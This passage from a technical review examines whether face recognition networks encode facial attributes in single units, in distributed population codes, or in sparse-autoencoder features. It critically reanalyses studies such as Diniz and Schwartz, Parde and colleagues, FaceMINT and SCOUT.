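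The histogram was a useful warning because it gave Teotia and colleagues a reason to check their data, which were skewed. But they did not test whether the network relied on gender.

### Is the FairFace network a recognition network?

Teotia and colleagues describe two of their six networks as recognition networks, but this is doubtful for the one trained on FairFace. They trained it on triplets, each of which needs two photographs of the same person, and the FairFace dataset has no obvious way to supply such pairs. Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019), in *FairFace*, collected 108,501 faces, mostly from Flickr, and paid workers to label each one with race, gender and age group, but they describe no identity labels. A survey of datasets, *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), also lists the dataset's task as race, gender and age classification.

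Teotia and colleagues report generating 80,000 triplets per training epoch but don't say how they chose the matching pairs. They could have paired altered copies of one photograph, such as different crops. The network would then have learned to match a photograph with itself, without having to match one person across different days, poses or hairstyles. Or they could have paired different people with the same race, gender and age labels, which would have trained the network to sort faces by demographic group. In either case, 86.8% would not be a recognition accuracy comparable to FaceNet's 99.6%.

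Teotia and colleagues found that the FairFace network had a narrow set of labels, most often for large parts of the face. They infer that it learned a poorer representation than FaceNet, which was trained on a much larger dataset. But the two networks also differ in architecture, and perhaps in task. Until someone explains the triplets, FaceNet is the only clear example of a recognition network among the six.

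### Predicting attributes from a single unit

Diniz and Schwartz (2021) report a stronger result for recognition networks in *Face Attributes as Cues for Deep Face Recognition Understanding*. They started from the 40 attributes in CelebA, including gender, glasses, hats, smiling, hair colour and nose shape, and looked for the units that carry them. They trained a ResNet-50 to identify people in VGGFace2 six times from scratch to make sure that the results didn't depend on one run.

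They use "filter" for a channel, which is what other researchers usually mean by a unit, and "neuron" for a single position in a channel's map. Some layers of the network have more than 800,000 such positions.

For each attribute and layer, they sampled 2,048 photographs for training and 6,144 for validation, half of them with the attribute. They used partial least squares, a method that compresses the layer's values into a few weighted sums that vary with the attribute. They kept eight sums and passed them to quadratic discriminant analysis. This simple classifier models how these sums are distributed with and without the attribute, then picks the more likely answer.

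To find the positions that mattered most, they computed a score called variable importance in projection (VIP) for each value $j$:

$$\mathrm{VIP}(j) = \sqrt{m\,\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} SS_i\,(W_{ij}/\|W_i\|)^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} SS_i}}$$

Here $m$ is the number of values in the layer, $k$ is the number of weighted sums, $W_{ij}$ is the weight of value $j$ in sum $i$, and $SS_i$ measures how much of the attribute is explained by sum $i$. The squared scores average 1 across a layer, so a score far above 1 means that a position contributes much more than most. For the attribute "Male", very few positions had high scores, and those that did were better predictors on their own.

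On CelebA's test photographs, predictions from the best layer for each attribute were correct 83.1% of the time, averaged over all 40 attributes. The best channel reached 79.5% and the best single position 77.4%, less than 6 percentage points below the whole layer. For gender, glasses and hats, predictions from a single position were correct more than 96% of the time. Diniz and Schwartz conclude that the network concentrates information about attributes in a few places instead of spreading it across the layer.

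### Two checks on the result

These averages look less impressive beside the score from always giving the more common answer. Few people in CelebA wear hats, so "no hat" is nearly always right. The second column below gives this score, calculated from the imbalance ratios in *Class Rectification Hard Mining for Imbalanced Deep Learning* (2017) and, for the first four attributes, from the shares that Zhang and colleagues give. The other columns give Diniz and Schwartz's results. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

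| Attribute | Always the more common answer | Best position | Best channel | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 58 | 96.2 | 96.4 | 97.7 |
| Smiling | 52 | 83.4 | 87.9 | 90.4 |
| Wearing Lipstick | 53 | 89.6 | 89.9 | 92.1 |
| Wavy Hair | 68 | 70.5 | 77.3 | 80.2 |
| Eyeglasses | 93 | 96.1 | 96.7 | 98.3 |
| Wearing Hat | 95 | 96.3 | 95.1 | 97.5 |
| Narrow Eyes | 89 | 75.2 | 72.4 | 71.3 |
| Wearing Necklace | 88 | 54.7 | 54.8 | 62.7 |
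| Average of all 40 | about 80 | 77.4 | 79.5 | 83.1 |

On average, the best position and the best channel are slightly less accurate than a rule that always gives the more common answer, whatever the photograph shows. They still carry information, however. Diniz and Schwartz trained their classifiers on evenly split samples, so training did not favour the common answer, and a classifier with no information would be right only about half the time. The best position scores 27 percentage points above that 50% baseline, compared with 33 for the layer.

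The imbalance makes some of the highest scores hard to interpret. With hats in 5% of photographs, an accuracy of 96.3% could mean finding every hat or missing nearly three quarters of them. The second is unlikely, because Zhang and colleagues found that compensating for imbalance during training brings the error rates of the two classes close together. Still, separate error rates for people with and without hats would have been more informative. The result for gender doesn't have this problem and is the clearest success in the table.

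Single units detect some concepts poorly partly because the labels are too unreliable for any unit to predict well. *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (2022) checked a sample of the photographs that CelebA labels as showing a necklace and judged 55.8% of those labels wrong, compared with 3% for glasses. One suspected reason is that the original annotators saw the full picture and the necklace lies outside the crop.

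The second check is whether the best position could have been chosen by luck. Diniz and Schwartz took the eight positions with the highest VIP scores in each layer, roughly 400 candidates in a ResNet-50, and kept the one that did best on the validation photographs. If all 400 were useless, the luckiest would be right only about 52% of the time on 6,144 evenly split photographs. The final scores also come from separate test photographs. So luck doesn't explain the results, but we can't infer how a typical position behaves from the best one's score.

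Diniz and Schwartz do not compare their network with an untrained one. They suggest that the early layers may predict attributes well simply because these layers contain so many values that almost any simple property could be recovered from them. Running the same search on an untrained ResNet-50 would show how much of the result is due to training. The comparison is worth making because other researchers have reported face-selective units in untrained networks.

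Another difficulty is that some attributes nearly coincide. According to *Implicit Diversity in Image Summarization*, 99% of the faces with lipstick are women. If that holds for CelebA, guessing "Wearing Lipstick" from gender alone would be correct about 88% of the time. The best position for lipstick was 89.6% accurate, so it might be little more than another gender detector.

The small average gap between one position and a whole layer may also understate what the layer contains. For "Narrow Eyes", the best position beats the best layer by about 4 points, which cannot happen if a classifier makes full use of a layer that includes that position. Either the eight weighted sums discard useful information, or the uneven test set favours the single position. The gap also varies widely between attributes, reaching 7 points for smiling and nearly 10 for wavy hair.

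The results also depended on the layer's depth. In the middle of the network, the eight best positions predicted attributes about as well as the whole layer, but in the last layers they did much worse than the whole layer for most attributes. Diniz and Schwartz suggest that units there become specialised for identification, so that information about attributes spreads across many of them. This substantially weakens the case for single units, because the last layers are closest to the template.

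### Earlier evidence from DeepID2+

In *Deeply learned face representations are sparse, selective, and robust*, Sun, Wang and Tang (2014) had already found selective units in the final layer of a recognition network. Their network, DeepID2+, had four convolutional layers and a final vector of 512 numbers. They trained it on about 290,000 photographs of 12,000 people and tested it on LFW, with people who were not in the training data.

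For some attributes, the best single coordinate predicted the attribute with about 97% accuracy. This accuracy weights the two classes equally, so a coordinate with no information would score 50% however rare the attribute was. That makes the figure easier to interpret than the test-set accuracies of Diniz and Schwartz. Features from local binary patterns, a hand-designed way of describing image texture, mostly scored close to 50% on the same test. Some coordinates were selective for particular people as well as for attributes.

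Selectivity was strong for attributes such as male, Black, Asian, child, senior, bald and grey-haired, but weaker for middle age and for black, blond or brown hair. Sun and colleagues explain that the latter attributes are either visually ambiguous or of little use for identification, since one person may appear with several hair colours. This fits the idea that units come to detect features that are useful for the task.

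Sun and colleagues use "sparse" in their title in a fairly mild sense. On average, 292 of the 512 coordinates were active for a given photograph, and each coordinate was active for 57% of photographs. When the researchers reduced every activation to on or off, one network's accuracy on LFW fell only from 98.70% to 97.67%, so which coordinates were active mattered more than how strongly they responded. This also means that recognition relied on a pattern across hundreds of coordinates, most of which no attribute describes well.

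Both studies also found units that signal an attribute by responding less. Sun and colleagues describe coordinates that are almost always inactive for a particular attribute, and Diniz and Schwartz found that glasses do not always produce high activations in the positions that best predict them. A classifier can use a weak response as easily as a strong one, but dissection relies on strong responses, so it would mislabel such a unit or leave it unlabelled.

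### The age of the evidence

Better networks have since replaced all of these. DeepID2+ dates from 2014, and the dissections and the work of Diniz and Schwartz date from 2021 and 2022. Teotia and colleagues noted that systems such as ArcFace were already more accurate than the network they trained on FairFace. Several of their networks also had very little training. The age and gender networks were trained for only two passes through their data, and the smile network was trained on 6,000 photographs.

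No published study appears to have labelled the individual units of an ArcFace-type network or a face recognition transformer using a dictionary of facial concepts. The existing procedures could run unchanged on the convolutional layers of an ArcFace-type network, but would need some adaptation for a transformer.

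## The case that facial information is spread across many units

Diniz and Schwartz found that, near the end of a recognition network, information about attributes is no longer concentrated in a few units. Alice O'Toole of the University of Texas at Dallas and her colleagues think this is normal for a template. They view a template as a population code, in which many units jointly represent each property. If so, a single unit's response mixes identity, gender, viewpoint and probably other things, and a list of unit labels would not describe what the template contains.

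Much of the evidence comes from an experiment in which Parde, Hill and colleagues deleted template units at random and measured what the remaining units could do. They first reported it in *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification* (2020). Parde, Colón and colleagues repeated the analysis on a second network with a different architecture in *Closing the gap between single-unit and neural population codes* (2021) and found the same pattern.

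### Deleting template units at random

The main network was a 101-layer ResNet with a template of 512 units, trained on 5.7 million images of 58,020 people. Its loss, Crystal Loss, scales every template to the same length but, unlike ArcFace's, has no margin. Parde and colleagues tested it on 22,248 faces of 3,531 people from the IJB-C benchmark. The network processed each face twice, once as a mirror image, and averaged the two results, so its templates do not distinguish left from right. "Viewpoint" here means how far a face is turned from the camera, in either direction.

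At each of several sizes, from 256 units down to 2, they drew 50 random samples of units and discarded the rest of the template. To test identification, they compared every photograph in one set of 5,562 with every photograph in another set of the same size, about 31 million pairs in all. They measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random pair of photographs of the same person has a higher cosine similarity than a random pair showing different people. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

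For gender, the researchers trained a linear classifier on most of the people and tested it on 300 others, repeating this until they had classified every photograph. They predicted viewpoint the same way with linear regression, using another network's angle estimates as the ground truth. They also measured how much of each unit's variation each property explains.

| | Identity | Gender | Viewpoint |
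|---|---|---|---|
| All 512 units | AUC near 1.0 | 91.1% correct | average error of 7.35 degrees |
| Fewer units | AUC of 0.95 with 16, 0.80 with 4 and 0.72 with 2 | steady decline | no better than chance with 32 |
| Units with a significant effect | 100% | 71.5% | 54.7% |
| Variance explained in a unit, average | 69.1% | 0.45% | 0.20% |
| Variance explained in a unit, range | 65.7 to 76.1% | about 0 to 4.1% | about 0 to 1.8% |

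The 0.95 comes from the preprint's abstract, and the other identification figures are the same in both versions. Identification accuracy depended little on which units were sampled. Predicting viewpoint took far more units than identification did, and Parde and colleagues report in the preprint that accurate prediction needed nearly half of them.

An AUC of 0.95 makes a working system sound more accurate than it is, because AUC averages over all thresholds, including very lax ones. If the cosines for same-person and different-person pairs both follow bell curves of equal width, a system with an AUC of 0.95 would reject about 78% of genuine pairs at an FMR of one in a thousand. Sixteen random units hold a surprising amount of information about identity, but not enough for a usable template.

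### How much each unit carries

The percentages of variance come from an analysis of variance, which splits a unit's variation into differences between groups of photographs and differences within them. For identity, each person is a group, so a share of 69.1% means that a unit's value varies much more between people than between photographs of the same person.

Some of that 69.1% would arise by chance, because 3,531 groups of about six photographs each can fit a lot of noise. A unit with random values would score about 16%. The usual correction for this lowers the share to about 63%, which is still very large.

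Identity was also bound to explain at least as much as gender on this measure, because all photographs of one person have the same gender label. The size of the gap was not guaranteed, though. If the template had contained a few strong gender units, gender would have explained a large share in those units, but the highest share that Parde and colleagues found was 4.1%.

The counts of significant units deserve less weight. With more than 22,000 photographs, a unit passes the test for gender if gender explains as little as 0.07% of its variance. The test is also too lenient because it treats photographs of the same person as independent. The finding that 71.5% of units separate gender therefore means only that weak traces of gender are common.

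Weak traces of gender in single units can add up to an accurate prediction. If a unit's values for men and women follow two bell curves of equal width, the average unit in this template would classify gender correctly about 53% of the time, and the best unit about 58%. If the units are also independent within each gender, combining 16 average units would give about 61%, 128 would give 78%, and all 512 would give 94%. The measured accuracy of 91.1% is close to this, so hundreds of barely informative units are enough to explain it without any gender detector.

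By these figures, only the most gender-sensitive template units could get a gender label, even under a lenient rule. When the score depends on rank, Stage I of Hierarchical Network Dissection labels a unit "male" if it responds more strongly to the man's photograph in 60% of man–woman pairs. Under the same bell-curve assumption, the average template unit responds more strongly to one gender in about 54% of pairs, and the most gender-sensitive unit does so in about 62%.

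### Directions across the whole template

Parde and colleagues next looked for directions in the template that separate the properties better than units do. They used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the templates vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. This produces 512 new axes in order of variance, each a weighted sum of all the units. *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2020) recommends such directions for explaining neural networks in general, because one neuron is often involved in several concepts and a few components can replace many neurons.

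Identity had its largest effects in the first components. The effects of gender peaked in two ranges, at about components 2 to 10 and 164 to 202, and those of viewpoint peaked at about 220 to 230. When Parde and colleagues predicted each property from 30 neighbouring components at a time, they predicted it best from the ranges where its effects were largest.

They also computed a direction for each property and compared it with the components. For identity they averaged each person's templates, for gender they used the classifier's line, and for viewpoint the regression weights. Identity lay mainly along the first 150 or so components, gender along components 150 to 200, and viewpoint along those after 200.

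This second comparison probably exaggerates the separation. Linear classifiers and regressions give extra weight to directions with little variance. If two components separate men from women equally well relative to their spread, and one has a tenth of the other's spread, the classifier gives it ten times the weight. The averages for identity are not adjusted this way, so they are weighted towards the early components. The effect sizes for single components do not depend on this weighting, and they also differ by property, so some separation is real. But it is rough, because gender also appears among the early components.

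The units themselves showed no such separation. Parde and colleagues calculated the cosine between each unit's own axis and each of the 512 components. Every unit's cosines were spread about evenly over all the components, as one would expect of an axis chosen without regard to any of the three properties. A gender unit would have had high cosines with the gender components and low ones with the rest.

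### What random deletion rules out

Identity information is not concentrated in a small set of the 512 units. If identification depended on 20 dedicated units, a random sample of 16 would miss all 20 about half the time. Roughly 25 of the 50 samples would then identify people no better than chance, while the others would do much better. Parde and colleagues found nothing like this split.

Duplication among the units does not explain why the samples did well either. For 95% of pairs of units, the correlation across photographs was below 0.17 in absolute value. Each unit contributes different information about who the person is. Parde and colleagues compare this to recognising a dog from either its tail or its snout.

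The argument also has a gap, because the tail and the snout in the comparison both have names. If one unit in a template measured nose width, another the fullness of a beard, and so on through 512 different features, a random sample of those units would also identify people well. Each unit would vary much more between people than between photographs of the same person, since a person's nose is much the same in every photograph. Such a unit could also respond only weakly to gender and viewpoint.

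The deletion results are evidence against a few dedicated units, and the effect sizes are evidence against units for gender or viewpoint. Neither rules out a template made up of units for other stable features. Parde and colleagues think that the information a unit uses to separate people is unlikely to be interpretable, but they did not try to match units to named concepts. The low correlations between units do make a fully nameable template less plausible, because it would need hundreds of nearly unrelated facial concepts. The Face Dictionary has only 50 concepts, and many of them occur together.

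### Face space

The idea of a face space, in which each face is a point and distance represents dissimilarity, comes from psychology. Hill, Parde and colleagues (2018) used it in *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks in the Face of Caricature* to study how one template can hold both identity and picture conditions. Their main network had the same architecture, loss and amount of training data as the one in the deletion experiment. They used controlled images, made from laser scans of 70 men and 70 women, instead of in-the-wild photographs. Each head was rendered from five viewpoints, from frontal to 60 degrees, under two kinds of lighting, which gave 1,400 images.

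They drew the templates on a flat map with t-SNE, a method designed to keep close neighbours together. The map divided roughly into a male and a female region. Within these regions, each person's templates formed a cluster that split by lighting, and the viewpoints within each lighting condition lay in order. Linear methods applied to the full templates classified gender correctly 98.2% of the time and lighting 95.2% of the time, and estimated viewpoint to within 6.3 degrees on average.

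A change of person therefore moves a template much more than a change of lighting or viewpoint does. This fits the deletion experiment, where identity had by far the strongest effect on every unit and viewpoint had almost no effect on any. That experiment's viewpoint predictor also worked on people whose photographs had not been used to fit it, so turning the head must shift different people's templates in a partly shared direction.

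The map is less reliable about gender. On the map, gender looks like the largest division in the space, but Parde and colleagues found that it explains less than 1% of an average unit's variance. The two results come from different images, which may explain some of the discrepancy. t-SNE also distorts large distances. Because neighbouring faces tend to share a gender, two regions can look far apart on the map even if they are close in the full space.

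Hill and colleagues also varied how distinctive each face was by moving its scan towards the average face, or 25% further away from it to make a caricature. The network identified caricatures more accurately than the true faces, mainly because caricatures of different people were less similar to one another. Images of faces close to the average no longer clustered by identity and instead grouped by gender, lighting and viewpoint. These results fit the idea that the network represents identity as a position relative to other faces. They would also occur if units detected features, since a unit for large noses should respond more strongly to a caricature of someone with a large nose.

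### From the experiments to a general claim

In their review, O'Toole and Castillo, who also worked on the deletion experiment, conclude that interpretable features cannot explain high-level representations of faces. One reason is that a recognition network is trained to separate people, and that task doesn't require it to encode the distinguishing information in units that a person could name. The loss depends on the angles between vectors, so rotating all the axes together would leave it unchanged. Parde and colleagues therefore think it very unlikely that training would happen to produce nameable axes, and they treat a unit as just one of the axes along which faces differ.

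*Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles of the human face processing* (2024) similarly describes networks trained on face recognition as difficult to interpret, and uses generative models designed to represent separate factors in separate units. Researchers who want units they can name may do better to train for them than to hope that recognition training produces them.

All the units in the template together give the viewpoint to within a few degrees, but a person testing them one at a time would miss this. Parde and colleagues imagine a neurophysiologist recording from single units as if from a brain. Nearly every unit would respond strongly to some people and weakly to others, so the neurophysiologist would call the units "identity-tuned". No unit's response would seem to depend on viewpoint, so the neurophysiologist would naturally conclude that the network had discarded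 it.

The word "cannot" in O'Toole and Castillo's conclusion is stronger than the experiments justify. Researchers have analysed the template for only a few properties, and they found directions that predict gender and viewpoint well. They can name these directions, but the evidence undermines the assumption that the nameable directions are the individual units.

A list of named features might also omit the layout of the face. *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration* (2024) reports that two networks trained on faces responded to changes in both the features and their arrangement. Existing dictionaries of concepts such as noses, beards and glasses have few terms for the spacing between features. This gap doesn't show that the information is spread across many units, because a single unit could in principle respond to spacing.

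### The reply from the unit-detector side

The simplest objection is that Parde and colleagues examined the wrong layer. They tested only the template, whereas Teotia and colleagues labelled channels in late convolutional layers. Parde and colleagues accept that visualising single units is useful in lower layers, where activations correspond to places in the image, and they expect single-feature detectors to be more likely early in visual processing. Both sides could be right if nameable channels exist in the middle of a network and later layers mix their signals. The results of Diniz and Schwartz suggest this, but the late channels that Teotia and colleagues labelled lie between these two cases, and the deletion experiment does not establish what those channels do.

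DeepID2+ is harder to reconcile with this view, because single units in its final layer predicted some attributes with about 97% accuracy. The best unit for gender in the template of Parde and colleagues would reach an estimated 58%. The networks differ in age, size and training data. DeepID2+ also sets each unit's negative values in this layer to zero, which could make single units more informative than they are in a template without this step. Running the test of Sun and colleagues on both kinds of template would show how much the results depend on the network.

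*Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain* describes identity-selective units that also distinguished new faces, and manipulating the network indicated that these units matter for recognition. Supporters of single units can cite these findings too. But in a population code where every unit separates people, any cut-off would pick out some units as "selective", and these could be useful without being a special kind of unit. Comparing them with units just below the cut-off would help show whether they are.

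On its project page for Network Dissection, MIT CSAIL describes interpretable units as "just a hint" and leaves open whether they are evidence that a network separates the factors behind an image.

### Newer networks

The deletion experiment used networks from around 2018. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2025) includes more than a dozen later methods on its timeline, from CurricularFace in 2020 to SapiensID in 2025. The results were replicated on a second architecture, so they are less likely to be specific to one ResNet, but both networks were convolutional.

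Because ArcFace-type networks are trained with a margin loss, identity should explain even more of each unit's variance in their templates, and viewpoint even less. Researchers could test this using only a network's templates for a labelled set of faces. The same test would work on a vision transformer.

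## The case for learned sparse features instead of single units

Parde and colleagues found that gender explains very little of the variance in any one template unit, although a classifier using all the units predicts gender well. Researchers who favour sparse features can accept both findings because they think the template contains concepts that people can name, each along its own direction with small weights on very many units. A direction spread evenly over 512 units gives each unit a weight of only 0.044 (1/√512), so the units would look uninformative one at a time. These researchers therefore learn a large set of directions and label those instead of single units.

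Stevens, Chao and colleagues argue for learned sparse features in vision networks in general in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (2025). They argue that network dissection struggles when one concept spans several neurons or one neuron encodes several concepts. For face recognition, most of the evidence comes from the University of Ljubljana, where Rot and colleagues built the FaceMINT software library (2025) and Todorov and colleagues built SCOUT (August 2026). The two projects share four authors.

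### Superposition

The usual explanation for directions that don't line up with units is superposition. According to this hypothesis, a network can represent more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write it as

$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j\,\mathbf{f}_j$$

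Here $\mathbf{x}$ is a vector of activations (such as a template), $\mathbf{f}_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, and $a_j \ge 0$ is its strength. The number of features $m$ is much larger than the number of units, but only a few strengths are above zero for any one input.

Two units can hold three features in this way. Suppose glasses have the direction (0.5, 0.87), a beard (−1, 0) and a hat (0.5, −0.87). The first unit has the value 0.5 both for a face with glasses and for a face with a hat, so neither label fits it. To recover the features, one can take the dot product of the template with each direction and set negative results to zero. For a face with only a hat, this gives 1 for the hat and 0 for the others. A face with glasses and a hat has the template (1, 0), which gives 0.5 for each of them, so both are still detectable but at half strength. This interference grows as more features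 appear together, so the scheme works only if most features are absent most of the time.

A 512-dimensional template could hold thousands of features with little interference between any two, because two random directions in that space typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in absolute value.

The hypothesis suits some facial properties better than others. Most photographs show no hat and no beard, but every face has an age, a skin tone and a nose of some width, so the strength of these properties would rarely be zero. The method should therefore work best for accessories and distinctive groups of people, and less well for ordinary variation in face shape.

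### How a sparse autoencoder learns directions

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the directions and strengths from activations alone, without concept labels. The version that Stevens and colleagues use computes

$$f(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

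The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ and the offsets $\mathbf{b}$ turn the template into a much longer list of numbers, and ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. Each entry of $f(\mathbf{x})$ is the activation of one sparse feature. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the features' directions, and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the template rebuilt from them. Training reduces the loss

$$L = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda\,\|f(\mathbf{x})\|_1$$

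The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second, the sum of all the activations multiplied by a constant $\lambda$, pushes the autoencoder to use few features.

That penalty also makes activations smaller than they should be, an effect called shrinkage. A TopK autoencoder avoids the problem by dropping the penalty and keeping only the $k$ largest activations. With $k = 2$, the activations (0.9, 0.1, 0.4, 0.6) become (0.9, 0, 0, 0.6). The BatchTopK variant applies the limit to a whole batch of images, so one face can have 40 active features if another has only 24. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the batch limit so the encoder can process one face at a time.

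A sparse feature is a direction combined with a threshold. The training loss doesn't depend on whether people can name the features, so someone still has to name each one, with the same risk of error as in naming a unit.

### FaceMINT

Rot and colleagues studied the templates of two networks, the convolutional AdaFace and the transformer SwinFace. For each network, they trained four kinds of autoencoder on Glint360K, a dataset of about 17 million face photographs. Each autoencoder had 65,536 features, 128 times the number of units in the template.

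Each original template unit and each principal component was active for about half of the photographs, while most sparse features were active for far fewer. But being active half the time doesn't show that an original unit mixes several concepts, because template values can be positive or negative, and any measurement centred on zero is positive about half the time, even one with a clear meaning such as nose width.

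The autoencoders rebuilt the templates almost perfectly, though some used many features to do it. One AdaFace autoencoder, a JumpReLU model, had 941 active features for an average template, nearly twice as many as the template has numbers. With that many features, an autoencoder can easily rebuild a template well even if the features mean nothing. Seven of the eight named AdaFace features that Rot and colleagues present come from this autoencoder. The SwinFace autoencoders were sparser, averaging between 200 and 301 active features.

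To find features they could name, the researchers sampled 200 features from each autoencoder, choosing only those active for between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000 photographs. Rarer features had too few images to compare, and features active for more than a tenth of the photographs almost never showed a pattern. The researchers also rejected any feature that only one person's photographs activated. Two examiners then independently inspected up to 256 of the images that activated each feature most strongly, and a feature got a name only if both examiners agreed on it.

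The eight autoencoders have about 1,600 features in total. Rot and colleagues present 16 named examples and say that relatively few features had an apparent meaning, but they don't report how many. The examples therefore show that nameable features exist, but not how common they are.

### A survey and some edited photographs

Rot and colleagues next showed the strongest images to 89 people, nine of them experts in biometrics, and asked them to describe in their own words what the images had in common. The researchers then judged whether each answer matched the feature's name. For five features, they also edited photographs to remove the named item and measured the activation again. They used 62 pairs of photographs for the bindi, a mark worn on the forehead, and 16 pairs for each of the others. The last column gives the average cosine between the templates of the original and edited photographs.

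| Feature | Respondents who agreed | Activation before editing | Activation after editing | Cosine of the templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caricatures, comics | 98.9% | | | |
| Infants | 97.7% | | | |
| Older men, beards | 97.7% | 1.67 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Bald white men | 97.7% | 0.47 | 0.02 | 0.75 |
| Mouth obstructed | 95.5% | | | |
| Young male Asians | 95.5% | | | |
| Bindi | 88.8% | 1.73 | 0.39 | 0.58 |
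| Overweight | 59.6% | | | |
| Squinting | 24.7% | | | |
| Red cheeks | 19.1% | | | |
| Large forehead | 16.9% | | | |
| Baseball caps | | 1.52 | 0.00 | 0.68 |
| Eyeglasses | | 0.17 | 0.002 | 0.88 |

The survey results fit the expectation that superposition works best for things most faces lack. Almost all respondents recognised drawings, babies and beards, but fewer recognised a large forehead, and some wrote "pointy nose" or "dark eyes" instead. The low scores also show that agreement between two examiners does little to guarantee that other people will see the same thing. Both examiners had accepted the last three names in the survey, but fewer than a quarter of respondents saw what they did.

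The edits are stronger evidence than the survey because they change the photograph but keep the person the same. The activation disappeared when the beard was removed. However, an edit can alter more than its target, and Rot and colleagues report no control edits, such as changing a different part of the face by a similar amount. The templates moved considerably, with an average cosine of 0.72 across the five features, but they still matched under the thresholds of 0.25 for AdaFace and 0.2 for SwinFace.

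Rot and colleagues conclude that, in most cases, only the named feature switched off, because the number of active features barely changed (for beards, it fell from 942 to 940). But the count would also barely change if similar numbers of features switched off and on, or if hundreds changed in strength. The beard feature's activation was 1.67, slightly below that autoencoder's average of about 1.95 for an active feature. If the features contribute about equally to the template, removing one of 942 would hardly change it, so a cosine of 0.73 implies that many others changed too.

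The names also suggest broader features than the selection rule allows. A feature active for at most one photograph in 1,000 can't respond to glasses in general, because about 7% of the faces in CelebA wear them. If Glint360K is similar, the "Eyeglasses" feature is inactive for at least 98% of photographs of people wearing glasses. Other features appear to depend on a combination of traits. For "Older men, beards", the photographs with the weakest activations included older men without beards and younger men with beards. A direction with a threshold can behave like this, because age or a beard alone may not be enough to exceed the threshold when the two together are.

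Some features also rely heavily on particular people. The 256 images that activate "Bindi" most strongly show only 41 people, and 92 of them are of the same person. The comparison sets of weakly activating images show 196 people on average.

### SCOUT's search for named concepts

Todorov and colleagues start from a concept and search for a feature that fits it. They trained a BatchTopK autoencoder with 8,192 features for each of four recognition networks, allowing an average of 32 active features per template.

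They score photographs with CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. For "bald", they use three phrases that describe the concept, such as "visible scalp", and three that describe its absence, such as "thick hair". The 1,024 photographs with the highest scores and the 1,024 with the lowest form two groups. The selectivity of feature $n$ for concept $c$ is

$$S_n(c) = r_n^+(c) - r_n^-(c)$$

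where $r_n^+$ is the share of the high-scoring group that activates the feature, and $r_n^-$ is the same share for the low-scoring group. A feature active for 700 photographs in the first group and 20 in the second has a selectivity of 0.68 − 0.02, or 0.66.

Todorov and colleagues run a second check on the ten features with the highest selectivity. They collect the 10,000 images that activate each feature most strongly, leaving out repeats of the same person, and keep the feature only if CLIP classifies at least 80% of them as showing the concept. This guards against features that are selective for a concept but activate most strongly on images of something else. For example, Stevens and colleagues describe a feature of another vision network, DINOv2, that responded to pictures of Brazil, but the ImageNet photographs that activated it most strongly were of lamps.

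The 80% rule is stricter for rare concepts than for common ones. If half of all photographs show a smile, a feature unrelated to smiling will reach about 50%, but a feature unrelated to baldness will reach only a few per cent because baldness is rare.

The groups are large enough to prevent a search through 8,192 features from turning up a strong match by luck. An unrelated feature active for 10% of photographs would typically have a selectivity of about 0.013 in either direction by chance, and the highest among 8,192 such features would be around 0.05. The greater risk is that a feature responds to something that accompanies the concept, such as old age in the case of baldness, and larger groups would not remove that risk.

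### Moving a template along a feature

To test a name, Todorov and colleagues move a template in the feature's direction and look at the result. If $\mathbf{x}$ is a template of length 1 and $\tilde{\mathbf{d}}_n$ is the feature's direction, also of length 1, the new template is

$$\mathbf{x}'(\alpha) = \frac{\mathbf{x} + \alpha\,\tilde{\mathbf{d}}_n}{\|\mathbf{x} + \alpha\,\tilde{\mathbf{d}}_n\|}$$

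The number $\alpha$ sets the size of the move, and the division restores the length to 1. A decoder, a separate network trained to turn templates back into pictures, then generates a picture of the altered face. CLIP scores the picture using different phrases from those used to select the feature, so the result can't depend on the exact wording of the original phrases. With $\alpha = 0.4$, CLIP's confidence that the face was bald rose by between 0.28 and 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the recognition network.

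The same move changes the match with the original template by an amount that follows from geometry. If the direction is at right angles to the template, their product is zero and the cosine between the old and new templates is

$$\cos(\mathbf{x}', \mathbf{x}) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \alpha^2}}$$

This gives 0.98 for $\alpha = 0.2$, 0.93 for 0.4 and 0.707 for 1. With 32 active features of similar strength, each typically contributes about 0.14 to a SCOUT template, so a move with $\alpha = 1$ adds about seven times the usual amount for a real face.

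Todorov and colleagues tried this large move along every feature, changing only one template in each LFW pair. They had fixed the threshold beforehand at an FMR of 1%. The table shows the resulting FNMR and how well each autoencoder reconstructs a template.

| Network | Cosine of original and rebuilt template | FNMR before the move | FNMR, average feature | FNMR, worst feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
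| iResNet-50 | 0.77 | 0.33% | 0.43% | 0.67% |
| iResNet-100 | 0.77 | 0.27% | 0.42% | 0.63% |
| ViT | 0.81 | 0.23% | 0.41% | 0.73% |
| Swin | 0.83 | 0.20% | 0.41% | 0.67% |

The largest increase is 0.50 percentage points, for the ViT, and Todorov and colleagues conclude that verification is essentially unchanged. Such a large move does little harm because very few same-person pairs in LFW start close to the threshold. Suppose two photographs of one person have a cosine of 0.65, and the feature's direction is at right angles to both templates. Moving one template multiplies the cosine by 0.707, which lowers it to 0.46. With a threshold of 0.2, the system still accepts the pair. It would newly reject only pairs whose cosine had been between 0.20 and 0.28.

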